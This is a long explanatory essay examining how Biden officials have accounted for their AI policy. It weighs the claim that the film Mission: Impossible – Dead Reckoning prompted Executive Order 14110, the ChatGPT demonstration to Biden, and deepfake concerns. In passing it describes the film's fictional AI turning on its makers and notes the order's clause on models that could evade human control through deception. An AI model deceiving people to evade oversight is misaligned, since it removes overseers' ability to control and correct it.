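# How Biden administration officials have explained their policy on frontier AI

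## What did the Biden administration do about AI, and who has told the story since?

During Joe Biden's presidency, from January 2021 to January 2025, his administration restricted exports of advanced computer chips to China, obtained safety promises from leading AI companies and issued a broad executive order on artificial intelligence, which Donald Trump revoked on the day he took office. Several officials who worked on these measures have explained why they acted when they did and why they didn't act sooner or go further. Some explained this while still in government, in interviews timed to a new policy, and others after they had left. Few outsiders saw the decisions being made, so these officials are often the only witnesses, and their reputations depend partly on how the story is told.

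### The measures and their dates

| Date | Event | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2022 | The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) publishes the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, on discrimination, privacy and other harms of automated systems | Nobody; the document is advisory |
| 7 October 2022 | The Commerce Department restricts sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them | Exporters, under penalty of law |
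| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | – |
| 4 May 2023 | Vice President Kamala Harris and senior aides meet the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House | Nobody |
| 21 July 2023 | The White House announces voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies | The companies, with no legal penalty for breaking their word |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Federal agencies, and large AI developers, who must report safety tests |
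| 1 November 2023 | Harris announces the AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside the Commerce Department | Nobody; companies cooperate by agreement |
| 24 October 2024 | Biden signs the National Security Memorandum on AI | Defence, intelligence and other agencies |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | – |

The Blueprint and the chip rules appeared within days of each other but came from separate parts of the government. The Blueprint reflected OSTP's concern with what automated systems were already doing to people's rights, while the chip rules grew out of the national security staff's concern with China. Neither placed duties on the American companies building the most capable models. The chief executives came to the White House seven months later, and Biden signed the order almost six months after that.

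Documents from the time cover part of that second interval. On 14 September 2023 the director of OSTP told a House subcommittee that 15 companies had made the voluntary commitments and that the administration was still developing an executive order (Prabhakar, 2023, *Testimony of Arati Prabhakar*). Biden and his aides settled the text on the Thursday before the signing, at an Oval Office meeting that ran 70 minutes instead of the planned 30, the Associated Press reported (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*). The order based its reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence.

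Trump's revocation of the order did not undo everything in the table. The chip rules were Commerce Department regulations with their own legal basis. Biden's former national security adviser pointed out in 2025 that the new administration had not discarded the National Security Memorandum either (*Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution).

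### The vocabulary

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the systems it refers to change from year to year. In 2020 it would have meant GPT-3, an OpenAI text generator that few people outside the field had heard of. In late 2025, Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, gave Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 as examples. An official who recalls thinking about "frontier AI" in 2021 was therefore thinking about much weaker systems than the listener probably has in mind.

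"Catastrophic risk" is the risk of very large harm, such as mass-casualty weapons or loss of human control over AI systems. Officials did not always distinguish it from other dangers. Prabhakar sorted AI risks under four headings: information integrity and fraud; safety and security; privacy and civil rights; and jobs and the economy. Safety and security included novel biological threats, attacks on critical infrastructure and crashes in automated vehicles. None of the headings included loss of control. Two years later Sullivan also used four headings, but his fourth was for existential questions, which he said he took seriously but found "too imponderable at the moment" to work on. So when former officials recall that the White House was worried about AI risk in 2023, they could mean faked voices, biased mortgage decisions or engineered pathogens.

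Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any cognitive task a person can. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that in his planning he treated it as a distinct possibility, but not inevitable, that AGI would arrive within a couple of years.

The remaining term, "scaling laws", refers to the finding that AI models improve predictably as computing power, data and model size grow. Researchers at OpenAI, several of whom later founded Anthropic, quantified the pattern in 2020. They found that it follows a power law. If *C* is the computing power spent on training, and data and model size grow suitably with it, the model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to *C*<sup>−α</sup>, where α is a small positive number. Each tenfold increase in computing power then cuts the error by about the same percentage. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a podcast interview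 recorded in late 2025, Buchanan described this work as the strongest technical signal of the period. The laws can be used to forecast how well a model will predict text, but not which abilities will appear at which level of error, or when the public will notice. This matters for Buchanan's account because somebody who believed in the laws in 2021 had good reason to expect rapid improvement but no particular reason to expect ChatGPT in November 2022.

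### The narrators

Bruce Reed was deputy White House chief of staff throughout Biden's term. Among the people who have talked at length about AI, he had the closest view of the president. Jeff Zients became chief of staff in February 2023, having run the COVID-19 response in the first part of the term, so he can say much more about how the executive order was made than about what the White House did on AI before ChatGPT.

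Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, was OSTP's acting head for most of 2022 and oversaw the Blueprint. Arati Prabhakar took over in early October, the week the Blueprint came out, and stayed until the end of the term. She had previously led DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and had worked as a technology executive and venture capitalist. Nelson saw the civil-rights strand of the policy firsthand but left government in February 2023, before the commitments and the order.

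Sullivan was national security adviser for all four years and now teaches at Harvard. He had authority over the chip policy and the memorandum, but he also had to deal with Afghanistan and Ukraine, and the host who interviewed him for The Cognitive Revolution called AI a relatively small part of his portfolio for most of that time. Buchanan worked mainly on AI. He arrived in 2021 as one of a small group of staff convinced that computing power would decide the AI competition, worked on the export controls, and later moved to a role with the chief of staff's office and the domestic side of the White House. He has returned to academia, at the Johns Hopkins school of international affairs.

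These people used to work together. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that Sullivan "deserves tremendous credit" for hearing his group out, and that Sullivan, Reed and the president gave it political cover at every turn. That may well be accurate, but agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers, because former colleagues have had years to settle on a common version.

### What each kind of testimony is worth

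Reed and Zients gave their best-known accounts while in office, to the Associated Press, for a story about the signing of the order. Such testimony has advantages because the events were months old at most, the speakers were named, and colleagues who remembered things differently were still in the administration. But the interviews also served to present the order and the president to the public. Zients recalled Biden telling him that the government could not move at "a normal government pace". The remark shows the president as engaged and impatient, and it comes from a subordinate whose job was to help him succeed. Boak and O'Brien carefully attributed it to Zients, but they had no obvious way to confirm it.

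Speeches and formal testimony from the same months are a useful but narrow check on such interviews. Biden told his audience at the signing that the next five or ten years would bring more technological change than the last fifty, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris on the Administration's Commitment* (2023). A transcript like this records what he was prepared to say in public that day, but not what had persuaded him.

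Four days after President Biden signed the executive order on AI, Landers and Barr (2023), in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, reported for ABC News that Barack Obama had helped to draft it. They cited "aides familiar with the situation", which doesn't make clear whether the aides worked for Obama or Biden. Anonymity can free a junior official to contradict the approved version, but this story flattered Obama and did Biden no harm. Because the aides are unnamed, readers cannot ask them what they saw at first hand, and nobody can be held responsible if the story turns out to be exaggerated.

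On 13 January 2025, a week before his term ended, Biden gave a farewell address on foreign policy and asked his successor to continue his work on AI and climate, according to Michigan Public's *Biden puts AI and climate at the top of the list* (2025). Exit speeches and interviews are good evidence of what an administration most wanted to preserve, but poor evidence of what it had cared about all along. By then the speaker knows which policies are in danger and which subjects have become more important, and AI had become far more important since 2021.

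The later podcasts are the richest source, but also the most affected by hindsight. They run for an hour or more, the hosts know the subject, and a guest who no longer needs clearance from a press office can admit to mistakes. Buchanan conceded to ChinaTalk that the technical threshold in the first chip rules was wrong, and that he would have moved earlier on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. Such admissions deserve some weight because they reflect badly on the speaker, but they do so only slightly when the regret is that the government did not go further in a direction the speaker had favoured from the start. The hosts are also mostly friendly. Buchanan mentioned that most of his White House group had already been guests on ChinaTalk, though his interviewer pressed him on a chart that showed exports of chip-making equipment to China doubling after the controls.

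Asked in 2025 what stood out from his time in government, Buchanan began with the hypotheses he had held in 2021 that had since come true. That is a natural way to answer, but forecasts that failed, or that nobody acted on, seldom come to mind first. People who know how events turned out also tend to overrate how predictable they were, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Such an answer can easily become a claim of credit, as when Buchanan said he was proud that the group had got some of the biggest actions done "before the whole world woke up". Of those who have told the story, however, he is the easiest to defend against the charge of hindsight, because an article he published in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020 had already argued that Washington should worry less about data and more about computing power. He also volunteered that when he first took up AI, around 2014 and 2015,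 he found it intriguing and did not know where it was heading.

Memoirs have so far added little on AI. Biden's *Promise Me, America* came out on 17 November 2026. The publisher's description, in Raising Readers' *Promise Me, America*, lists infrastructure, manufacturing, health costs, climate, NATO and Ukraine among its subjects, but not AI. The summary by Barrow (2026), in *Joe Biden's White House memoir is an unapologetic defense of four years*, focuses on the 2024 election, Gaza, Afghanistan and the pandemic relief bill, and doesn't mention AI either. The 480-page book may still include a passage on AI, but nobody has presented AI as one of its themes.

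Even a chapter on AI in Biden's memoir would need to be read with caution. Biden wrote the book with a "small editorial team", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and on a faster schedule than most presidents accept, according to the Miller Center's *Joe Biden*. *Joe Biden's book called out over lack of accountability* (Shoaib, 2026), a survey of the reviews, reported that reviewers largely found the book defensive and short on reflection. Biden is also not giving the usual round of interviews, in which someone might ask him about AI. A former aide, Steve Ricchetti, discussed the book in his place for PBS News' *Biden releases memoir recounting his presidency and decision to drop out* (2026).

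Harris published *107 Days*, about her short campaign for president, in September 2025. Fortune (2025) noted that she concedes mistakes in it, which Biden's reviewers could not say of him. In Seoul in October 2026, she warned that the "window is shutting" for AI safeguards and named loss of human control among the dangers, according to The Straits Times' *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation* (2026). She was arguing for what governments should do now, so her remarks are weak evidence of what she or Biden thought in 2023.

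Some of the officials' claims are easier to check than others. Dates and official acts are easy to check, such as whether the chip rules preceded ChatGPT. Reports that the president's science advisers devoted two meetings to AI can be checked against the council's public agendas. Checking a claim about what someone believed in 2021 requires something that person wrote or said at the time, which exists for Buchanan but is harder to find for others. Sullivan's recollection that demonstrations of AI systems impressed him early in his tenure is hard to check because it includes no date or company name.

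Claims about what motivated Biden himself, including the story that a *Mission: Impossible* film added to his worries, depend on the accounts of people who worked for him. Claims about what the administration could not have done are the hardest to check, because there is no record of it trying. Readers can test each of the officials' explanations by asking which dated document, or which witness with nothing to gain, would contradict it if it were false.

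## Did a Mission: Impossible film lead to the executive order?

The Mission: Impossible film may have added to President Biden's unease about AI, but it cannot have started his administration's work on AI, and nobody has produced evidence that it changed Executive Order 14110. The best-known story about Biden's own motives is that the film frightened him into signing the order. That story comes from a remark by an aide, Bruce Reed, who did not say the film had that effect.

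### What Reed told the Associated Press

Reed told Boak and O'Brien of the Associated Press (AP) that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* with the president one weekend at Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland. The film's villain is "the Entity", an AI that has turned on its makers. It sinks a submarine in the opening minutes, killing the crew, and later manipulates digital information to gain power over the world's governments.

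Reed said of the screening that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI" before the film, he "saw plenty more to worry about". People often use this kind of conditional half in jest, and the word "more" implies that Biden was already worried. Reed did not mention the order in that sentence. Nor did he say that Biden had asked a question, given an instruction or changed his mind after the film. He may have told the reporters more, but nobody has published it.

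The remark's place in the story also matters. Boak and O'Brien mentioned the film only after describing months of meetings, and they introduced it by observing that AI was "seemingly inescapable" for Biden, even when he was relaxing. An early version of their story, which Fortune's website carried on the morning of the signing as *Biden signing new AI order* (2023), took longer to reach the film. In it, Biden first tells civil society advocates in a San Francisco hotel ballroom in June to take as long as they need, hears a Nobel Prize-winning physicist on how AI could help explain the origins of the universe, and sees a scientist model 100-year floods.

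In that version, the two reporters wrote that the possibility of false images and sounds had led the president to prioritize labelling and watermarking AI-generated material in the order. They did not claim that the film had influenced the order.

### How the remark became a cause

Two days later, Fortune's own reporters made a stronger claim. In *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order*, Hagy and Jones (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire Biden to sign" the order. The headline made a passing remark sound like an official disclosure. Further down, they added that the order had been months in the making, that nobody knew when Biden had seen the film, and that, according to Reed, the technology had alarmed Biden before he saw it. Biden's alarm probably did come first, but Reed's published quotations don't establish this, so Hagy and Jones seem to have inferred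 the sequence and attributed it to Reed.

Entertainment sites went further, some of them in a joking tone. The A.V. Club's *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission: Impossible* dated Biden's serious interest to after the screening and suggested that Ethan Hunt, Cruise's character, "may have pushed Biden over the edge", though the writer conceded near the end that the film was not the only thing that had convinced Biden. ComicBook's *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Made President Joe Biden Afraid of AI* made the strongest claim, that Biden "was inspired to issue such an order after watching" the film. It also said the screening took place during "a break in policy-making", which makes it sound like part of the work on the order, whereas the AP had described only a weekend's relaxation.

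Other outlets stayed closer to the original. GameSpot's *Mission Impossible: Dead Reckoning Increased President Biden's Worries About AI* claimed no more than its title and noted that the screening came before the order was announced. In *Biden's AI concerns were fuelled by a Mission: Impossible movie night*, for The Independent, Kilander (2023) described both the film and the official meetings, and kept them separate. JoBlo's *Joe Biden grew more concerned over AI after seeing latest Mission Impossible* went further than these two, but not as far as ComicBook, in saying that the screening "may have offered a turning point". Military.com's *Biden Got Freaked Out About AI and National Security* (2023) reported that the film had "particularly alarmed" the president, more than faked images and cloned voices had, and that his concerns "culminated" in the order. Reed had not ranked these concerns,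 and his strongest words in the AP text, "incredible and terrifying", were about voice cloning.

Some coverage also contained small errors. The A.V. Club and GameSpot both overstated Reed's rank by calling him the White House chief of staff. He was one of three deputies to the chief of staff, Jeff Zients, whom the AP had quoted in the same story. AIPressRoom's *Biden Apparently Got Scared of AI After Watching the New "Mission: Impossible"*, a repost of a mocking item, attributed the AP interview to PBS, most likely because PBS had carried the AP's story on its website.

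Finally, two conservative outlets presented what had been a journalist's inference as an admission by Reed. Fortune and ComicBook had stated the causal link in their own voice. Blaze News' *Villain in action movie helped prompt Joe Biden's latest executive order* attributed it to the "chief of staff", meaning Reed, and said the film had made Biden more determined to issue the order. The Western Journal said the film had "absolutely influenced" Biden, because "Reed himself said so". It also criticised Reed for bringing up the sinking of the submarine, although that description came from the AP's reporters.

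None of these outlets reported a new interview with Reed or anyone else who was at Camp David, so their repetition of the same sentence adds no evidence. Reed did speak at length to Politico Magazine that week, giving two interviews about technology policy and AI for a profile of him. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* (2023) traces his and Biden's thinking through social media, privacy law and a White House meeting with critics of the technology industry, but doesn't mention the film. The omission proves little, since an editor may have cut the anecdote or the reporter may have thought it stale. Still, if Reed had thought the story important, a profile about his role in leading the drafting was the natural place for it.

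### What the dates rule out

Hagy and Jones noted that *Dead Reckoning* opened on 12 July 2023. Levy (2024) reports in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* that Prabhakar had shown Biden ChatGPT on a laptop that March. The chief executives of four AI companies came to the White House in May, and the San Francisco meeting took place in June. The film therefore cannot have first made Biden take AI seriously, contrary to The A.V. Club's headline.

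Nobody has published the date of the screening, but press pool reports narrow it down. The pool is a small rotating group of journalists who follow the president and send notes to the rest of the press corps. *Pool Reports of July 14, 2023* (Puzzanghera, 2023) recorded that the Bidens' helicopter left for Camp David that Friday afternoon, two days after the film's release. *Pool Reports of July 16, 2023* (Petrizzo, 2023) recorded that the president left Camp David on Sunday evening. That was the first weekend he could have seen the film there, unless the studio had sent a copy early.

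Neither journalist could report what the president watched. But two weeks later, the pool went into a cinema with the Bidens and noted where they sat, as The American Presidency Project's *Pool Reports of August 1, 2023* (2023) shows. The film was *Oppenheimer*, according to The Hill's *Biden sees 'Oppenheimer' night Trump gets indicted on Jan. 6 charges* (2023). The Hill also quoted a podcast interview released that week, in which Biden was asked what television show was most accurate about Washington and joked, "Mission Impossible". He may have had the new film in mind, but the joke doesn't depend on it.

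Biden could also have watched the film later. According to another pool report kept by The American Presidency Project (2023), he was scheduled to arrive at Camp David in mid-afternoon on 17 August, but that was a Thursday, which fits the AP's "one weekend" less well. September and October are also possible.

The July weekend is the date that best fits the claim that the film caused the policy. Seven companies announced their safety commitments five days after Biden left Camp David. The White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists 20 foreign governments, from Australia to the United Arab Emirates, that the administration had already consulted about the commitments. Officials could not have negotiated with the companies and consulted 20 governments between a Sunday night and a Friday, so even if Biden saw the film that weekend,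 at least this part of the policy did not come from it.

According to the same fact sheet, the administration was "currently developing an executive order". FedScoop's news report on the commitments, *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*, also described an order in development. This is strong evidence that the film did not prompt the order, but not quite proof, because the fact sheet doesn't give the date when drafting began. Biden could conceivably have seen the film on 15 July and asked for an order the following Monday. Reed would then have seen the president conceive the order, led the work on it and left out how it began when the AP asked him about it. If the screening took place in August or later, the film could not have prompted the order, which was already in preparation.

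More than three months passed between the fact sheet and the signing, and the dates don't show whether Biden's sense of urgency changed in that time. Zients did not date Biden's remark about "a normal government pace", so it could have come before or after the film. Even if Biden already wanted an order, he might well have pressed harder for it after watching the film.

The film could also have affected what the order emphasised, and the order's text is a partial test of this. The Entity is frightening because nobody can control it. The order does touch on that danger, as its definition of the powerful models it covers includes those that could evade human control through deception. But AI researchers had been warning about this for years, so the film isn't needed to explain the clause. The provisions that the AP linked to Biden's own reactions were those on labelling and watermarking, which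 deal with fakes. Kilander reported that at the signing Biden described a faked version of himself that had made him ask "When the hell did I say that?", which is an example of ordinary fraud rather than of AI escaping human control.

### Reagan and *WarGames*

Films have influenced presidents before, and the best-documented case also began at Camp David. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes it in *Dark Territory*, his history of cyber war. On Saturday 4 June 1983, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, which had opened the day before. In the film, a teenager breaks into the main computer of the North American Aerospace Defense Command and nearly starts a third world war. The following Wednesday, Reagan met cabinet secretaries, national security staff and 16 members of Congress to discuss a new nuclear missile and arms talks with the Soviet Union. He put down his index cards, described the plot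 in detail, and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?"

Vessey's staff took the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who dealt with the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. A week later, Vessey told Reagan that the problem was "much worse than you think". Memos, working groups and studies followed. On 17 September 1984, 15 months after the screening, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a confidential directive on the security of telecommunications and computer systems. According to Kaplan, this was the first time an American president or a White House directive had addressed what people now call cyber warfare.

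Every step in this account has a date or a witness, and usually both. In his New York Times article *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, Kaplan (2016) cites interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library as his sources. Others have since confirmed parts of the account. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies*, Lawrence Lasker, who co-wrote the film and whose parents were friends of the Reagans, recalls arranging the screening through the first lady's office. Mark Weinberg, then an assistant press secretary, attended and remembers Nancy Reagan breaking the silence at the end by asking whether it could really happen. Some later retellings, such as The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*, simply cite Kaplan and add no new evidence,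 much like the articles that quoted Reed.

The case for *WarGames* as a trigger is also strong because the film followed a long period of inaction. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had warned in a 1967 paper that anyone who got into one part of a computer network could move through the rest. A few specialists in the Pentagon and the NSA worried about the problem for more than a decade, but no president adopted a policy on it. Within 15 months of Reagan's question, there was one. In 2023, the policy was already under way when *Dead Reckoning* came out, so it is harder to identify that film as a trigger.

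Even the influence of *WarGames* had limits. Vessey could answer within a week only because Latham already knew that the NSA had been breaking into other countries' communications and that those countries could do the same to the United States. The film's writers had consulted Ware, who assured them that a hacker could get into the command's computer because some officers left a line open in order to work from home. The film brought Ware's warning to the president after government channels had failed to. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, uses the term "WarGames Effect" for cases where experts advise on a frightening film in the hope that the public or politicians will act.

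Latham's draft of the directive had put the NSA in charge of securing computers throughout the country, including private ones. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman and civil libertarian, got a law passed that took this power away. The subject then dropped out of high-level politics for about a dozen years. The technology lawyer Kevin Bankston told MEL Magazine that congressional committees also showed clips from the film during hearings on the first federal anti-hacking laws. Readers can check this against the hearing records.

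Weinberg described the screening but rejected the wider suggestion that films had shaped Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. He said Reagan watched films for entertainment and had formed his views long before. Weinberg is a loyal former aide and might be expected to say this, but it is useful to distinguish between a film shaping a president's views and reinforcing them. *WarGames* prompted Reagan to ask about a danger he had apparently not considered, but by Weinberg's account it reinforced what he already thought about nuclear weapons. Reed likewise described a film reinforcing what Biden already thought.

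Reed's account matches only Weinberg's part of the Reagan story, in which an aide who was in the room thought the film had made an impression. Nobody has described Biden raising *Dead Reckoning* at a meeting, telling an official to look into it, or receiving a memo in reply. One dated example of any of these would make the case for the film's influence much stronger.

### What the story did for each side

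The story was good publicity for the White House. The AP emphasized Biden's "deep personal interest" in AI. Two meetings of a science advisory council are better evidence of that interest than a film, but readers are less likely to remember them. The anecdote also showed an 80-year-old president watching a popular summer film and coming away with the same fears as other viewers. Nothing suggests that the White House tried to use the anecdote to explain the policy, and Reed's wording was modest.

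Opponents found the story more useful. Blaze News called it a "bizarre revelation". The Western Journal complained that Biden was "seemingly allowing" action films "to dictate real-world policy", and objected that no AI of the time could have sunk a submarine as the Entity does. The item that AIPressRoom reposted dwelt on Biden's age, which was already a political problem for him a year before the election. The columnist Taylor Millard wrote that this might be the only executive order "ever inspired by Tom Cruise". He also wrote that the film had reportedly left the president shaken, which is more than Reed had said.

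Friendlier writers also made jokes. The A.V. Club wondered what Biden might achieve if Cruise made a film about climate change or gerrymandering. Popverse's *Tom Cruise's Mission: Impossible influences how the US will regulate the development of AI* was more cautious than its headline, conceding that the film might not have influenced policy the way *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's 1906 novel about the meatpacking industry, had.

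The critics' argument would have been weak even if the film had led to the order, because how a president came to worry about something doesn't determine whether the worry is justified or the policy sound. Some lawmakers suppressed smiles when Reagan retold the plot of *WarGames*, but a week later his top general told him that he had been right to ask. The Western Journal was correct about the submarine, but the order did not assume that such a machine existed. It required developers to report the results of safety tests on real models, and critics could attack that requirement on its merits.

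From 2024 onwards, the anecdote is hard to find in books, commentary or coverage of the sequel, *The Final Reckoning*. *WarGames*, by contrast, still had admirers in Washington decades later. *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*, from the Washington think tank New America, ranked it among the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. Timing may explain part of the difference. Trump had revoked the order four months before the sequel opened in May 2025, which left little to mock. Biden's former officials also had better stories to tell about themselves. In the summer of 2024, Levy opened his WIRED profile of Prabhakar with her laptop in the Oval Office, a scene in which the president learns about AI from his science adviser rather than from a film.

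## What do officials say made the president and his staff take AI seriously in 2023?

Officials say Biden and his staff came to take AI seriously because of a demonstration of ChatGPT in the Oval Office, a meeting with critics of the technology industry, and a fake of Biden that he could not tell from the real thing. Several also say the government's handling of social media had taught them that it acts too late. These explanations are compatible, and records from 2023 support parts of them. But the officials tend to name an event they witnessed as the turning point, and the dangers they describe don't explain the part of the executive order that dealt with the most powerful models.

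### The ChatGPT demonstration

Prabhakar gave her fullest account of the demonstration to Steven Levy of WIRED in the spring of 2024. Shortly before the demonstration, Biden had presented Bruce Springsteen with the National Medal of Arts and joked at the ceremony about a lawsuit between Delaware, his own state, and Springsteen's New Jersey. Prabhakar had never heard of the case and thought it would make a fun subject. The group asked ChatGPT to explain the case so that a first grader could follow it, then to write a Supreme Court brief, and then to write a song about it in Springsteen's style. They also generated a picture of Biden's dog, Commander, sitting behind the president's desk.

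Prabhakar remembered Biden's reaction as "Wow, I can't believe it could do that." She said he already knew about AI, but the demonstration gave him direct experience of it and gave her a chance to explain that such models are computer systems that make statistical predictions from data. When Levy asked which issues engaged Biden most afterward, she said the main change was in "his sense of urgency", then listed the broad categories of risk that the order later covered.

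TIME's *Arati Prabhakar* (2024), a short profile published that September, tells the story more briefly, omitting Springsteen and the pictures but adding the president's questions. According to Prabhakar, Biden immediately wanted to know how people would use the technology, what other countries were doing, and what the implications and risks were. After that, she said, "we were off to the races".

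She had described Biden's questions in similar terms much earlier, in an August 2023 interview with the Associated Press that Fortune carried as *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be coming 'fast'* (2023). She said he wanted to understand what AI was and how people were using it, and then went straight to the consequences. She was summarising several conversations, however, and didn't mention a demonstration. Biden probably did ask such questions, but he may not have asked all of them on the day of the Springsteen song.

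Biden's *Remarks on Presenting the National Medal of Arts and the National Humanities Medal* (2023) support other details of Levy's account. Biden told Springsteen about a lawsuit that left Delaware owning the river up to the high-water mark on the New Jersey side, and suggested that Delaware might be able to claim him too. He spoke late in the afternoon of 21 March, so if Levy has the month right, the demonstration took place in the last eleven days of March.

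Reed provided some further support on the day of the signing, when he told Boak and O'Brien that Biden had seen fake images of his dog and how AI "can make bad poetry". This sounds like the picture of Commander and the Springsteen song, and Reed said it about six months before WIRED published Prabhakar's story. He may have been in the room or heard about it from her. Reed also listed fake images of Biden himself and cloned voices, which Prabhakar did not mention, so Biden had probably seen more than one demonstration. Axios (2023) had reported in July that aides regularly walked Biden through the latest AI applications.

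Some journalists embellished the story, as they had with the film. Quartz reported that Biden himself asked ChatGPT the first question, whereas Prabhakar had said "we" asked it. In Business Insider, Varanasi (2024) wrote that Biden signed "sweeping legislation" a few months later, but he signed an executive order, not a law passed by Congress. Levy and TIME both wrote that the order came six months after the demonstration, when it came seven months after.

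TIME also made the strongest claim, that the order might not have happened without Prabhakar. This is hard to believe, because ChatGPT was already famous and the heads of four AI companies were at the White House within six weeks of the demonstration. Levy's introduction gives a more plausible account, in which ChatGPT had stunned the world and somebody had to show it to the president. Prabhakar claimed only that Biden felt more urgency.

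### Reed's meeting with Tristan Harris

Reed's account centres on a different event, a meeting in spring 2023 with Tristan Harris and the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the harms of social media and AI. Reed had helped to set up the non-profit. He told Politico Magazine about the meeting for its November 2023 profile of him, in which he also described his fear of voice cloning and fraud. He had told the AP that three seconds of someone's voice were enough to fake an entire conversation.

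Harris, who had held a senior post at Google, has confirmed that he was in regular contact with the administration, but he has not confirmed the details of that meeting. In June, after he and others had met Biden in San Francisco, he told NPR that their discussion had not dealt with specific regulations, but that he was discussing these with officials elsewhere, including at OSTP (KALW, *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence*, 2023). One idea he favoured was to make companies liable for harm caused by their models, which might slow the race to release them.

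Reed came to AI with settled views about technology companies. According to *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026), he had advised Common Sense Media, a group that rates films and technology for parents, from 2015 to 2020, and had been a lead negotiator on California's 2018 privacy law. He heard the case against the companies from people he had worked with. The meeting may have given him new examples and alarmed him more, but it is unlikely to have changed his general outlook.

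Biden heard from some of the same people. Boak (2023) reported in *Biden is calling in all the AI bigwigs to debate the future* that the president was to meet eight experts in San Francisco, and named three: Harris; Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media; and Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI. Reed had past ties to the organisations of two of the three. Boak didn't report who chose the guests, but if Reed had a say, some of what he learned from critics of the industry reached Biden through the same people.

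People in the industry also had access to the president. Biden joined the chief executives at the White House in May, and the day before the San Francisco meeting he attended one of his fundraisers at the invitation of Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Yet executives do not appear in officials' best-known stories about how the White House became alarmed. Reed came closest to crediting them in 2026, when he told Hendrix he had learned in government that the executives themselves recognised the risks to society and national safety. In 2023, officials who wanted to show they were holding companies to account had little reason to say the companies had helped persuade them.

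### The fake of Biden

Ben Buchanan, then the White House special adviser on AI, gave a third explanation in June 2024. He told the podcast Washington AI Network (2024) that Biden had seen a deepfake of himself and couldn't tell the difference. Buchanan recalled Biden talking about it once in the Oval Office and again at the signing of the order. He described it as "a catalyzing thing", though it isn't clear whether the phrase was his or Biden's.

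This explanation has the best support of the three. Biden himself described the fake at the signing. After leaving office, Reed said in a podcast interview, Sidecar's *From White House Strategy to Youth Safety Tools*, that deepfakes had "scared the heck out of him", because governments and societies depend on trust. Harris, who had no need to defend the president's policy, told KALW that he had concentrated on "truth, trust and democracy" when he spoke to Biden. He mentioned a viral video in which Biden appeared to announce a military draft, and a false photograph of a bombed Pentagon.

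None of these people said when Biden first saw the fake of himself. If he saw it before the demonstration in March, it could have started his interest in AI. By September the order was already well advanced, so seeing the fake then could only have reinforced his concern or affected particular provisions.

### The lesson from social media

Officials have most often cited the lesson of social media. In July 2023, Zients told Axios that one of the lessons was that "we've got to move fast — we cannot chase this technology". Boak and O'Brien reported Biden's view that the government had been late to address the risks of social media, and that young people were now struggling with their mental health as a result.

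This was a real motive for Reed, at least, who had worked on the problem long before ChatGPT. He told Sidecar that he first became interested as a parent, when the iPhone came out and his children were young. He and his wife spent a lot of time working out what to allow. He later worked on the issue in the Obama administration and then on the California law, so he probably didn't invent the comparison in 2023 to justify a new policy.

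Zients also used this lesson in an interview to argue that Congress should give the government more authority over AI companies. The comparison gave supporters of regulation a reply to opponents who might say that nobody yet knew what harm chatbots would do, since by the time the evidence was clear, companies and users would have settled into habits that were hard to change. It also appealed to both parties, because parents of every political persuasion worried about their children's phones. *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Arati Prabhakar* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that several speakers drew the same comparison at an OSTP event in June 2024. Education Secretary Miguel Cardona wondered how much of the youth mental health crisis early rules might have prevented, and Senator Mark Warner and Representative Don Beyer also warned against repeating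 the failure.

The comparison gives very little guidance on what to do. Someone who believes the government was too slow on social media could support voluntary promises, an executive order, a new regulator or a ban. Reed has since used it to argue, perhaps rightly, for a different measure. In *We Make Sure Kids' Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* (2026), he called children the "crash-test dummies for social media" and argued for independent testing of the chatbots they use, which a new institute he leads at Common Sense Media will carry out.

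Social media is also a poor guide to some of the dangers the order addresses. Its harms built up over years, across millions of users, and a government that noticed them late could still have acted. A pathogen designed with the help of AI could kill many people before anyone could learn from the mistake. This danger is an even stronger reason to act early, but it requires different measures, such as testing a model for particular abilities before its release.

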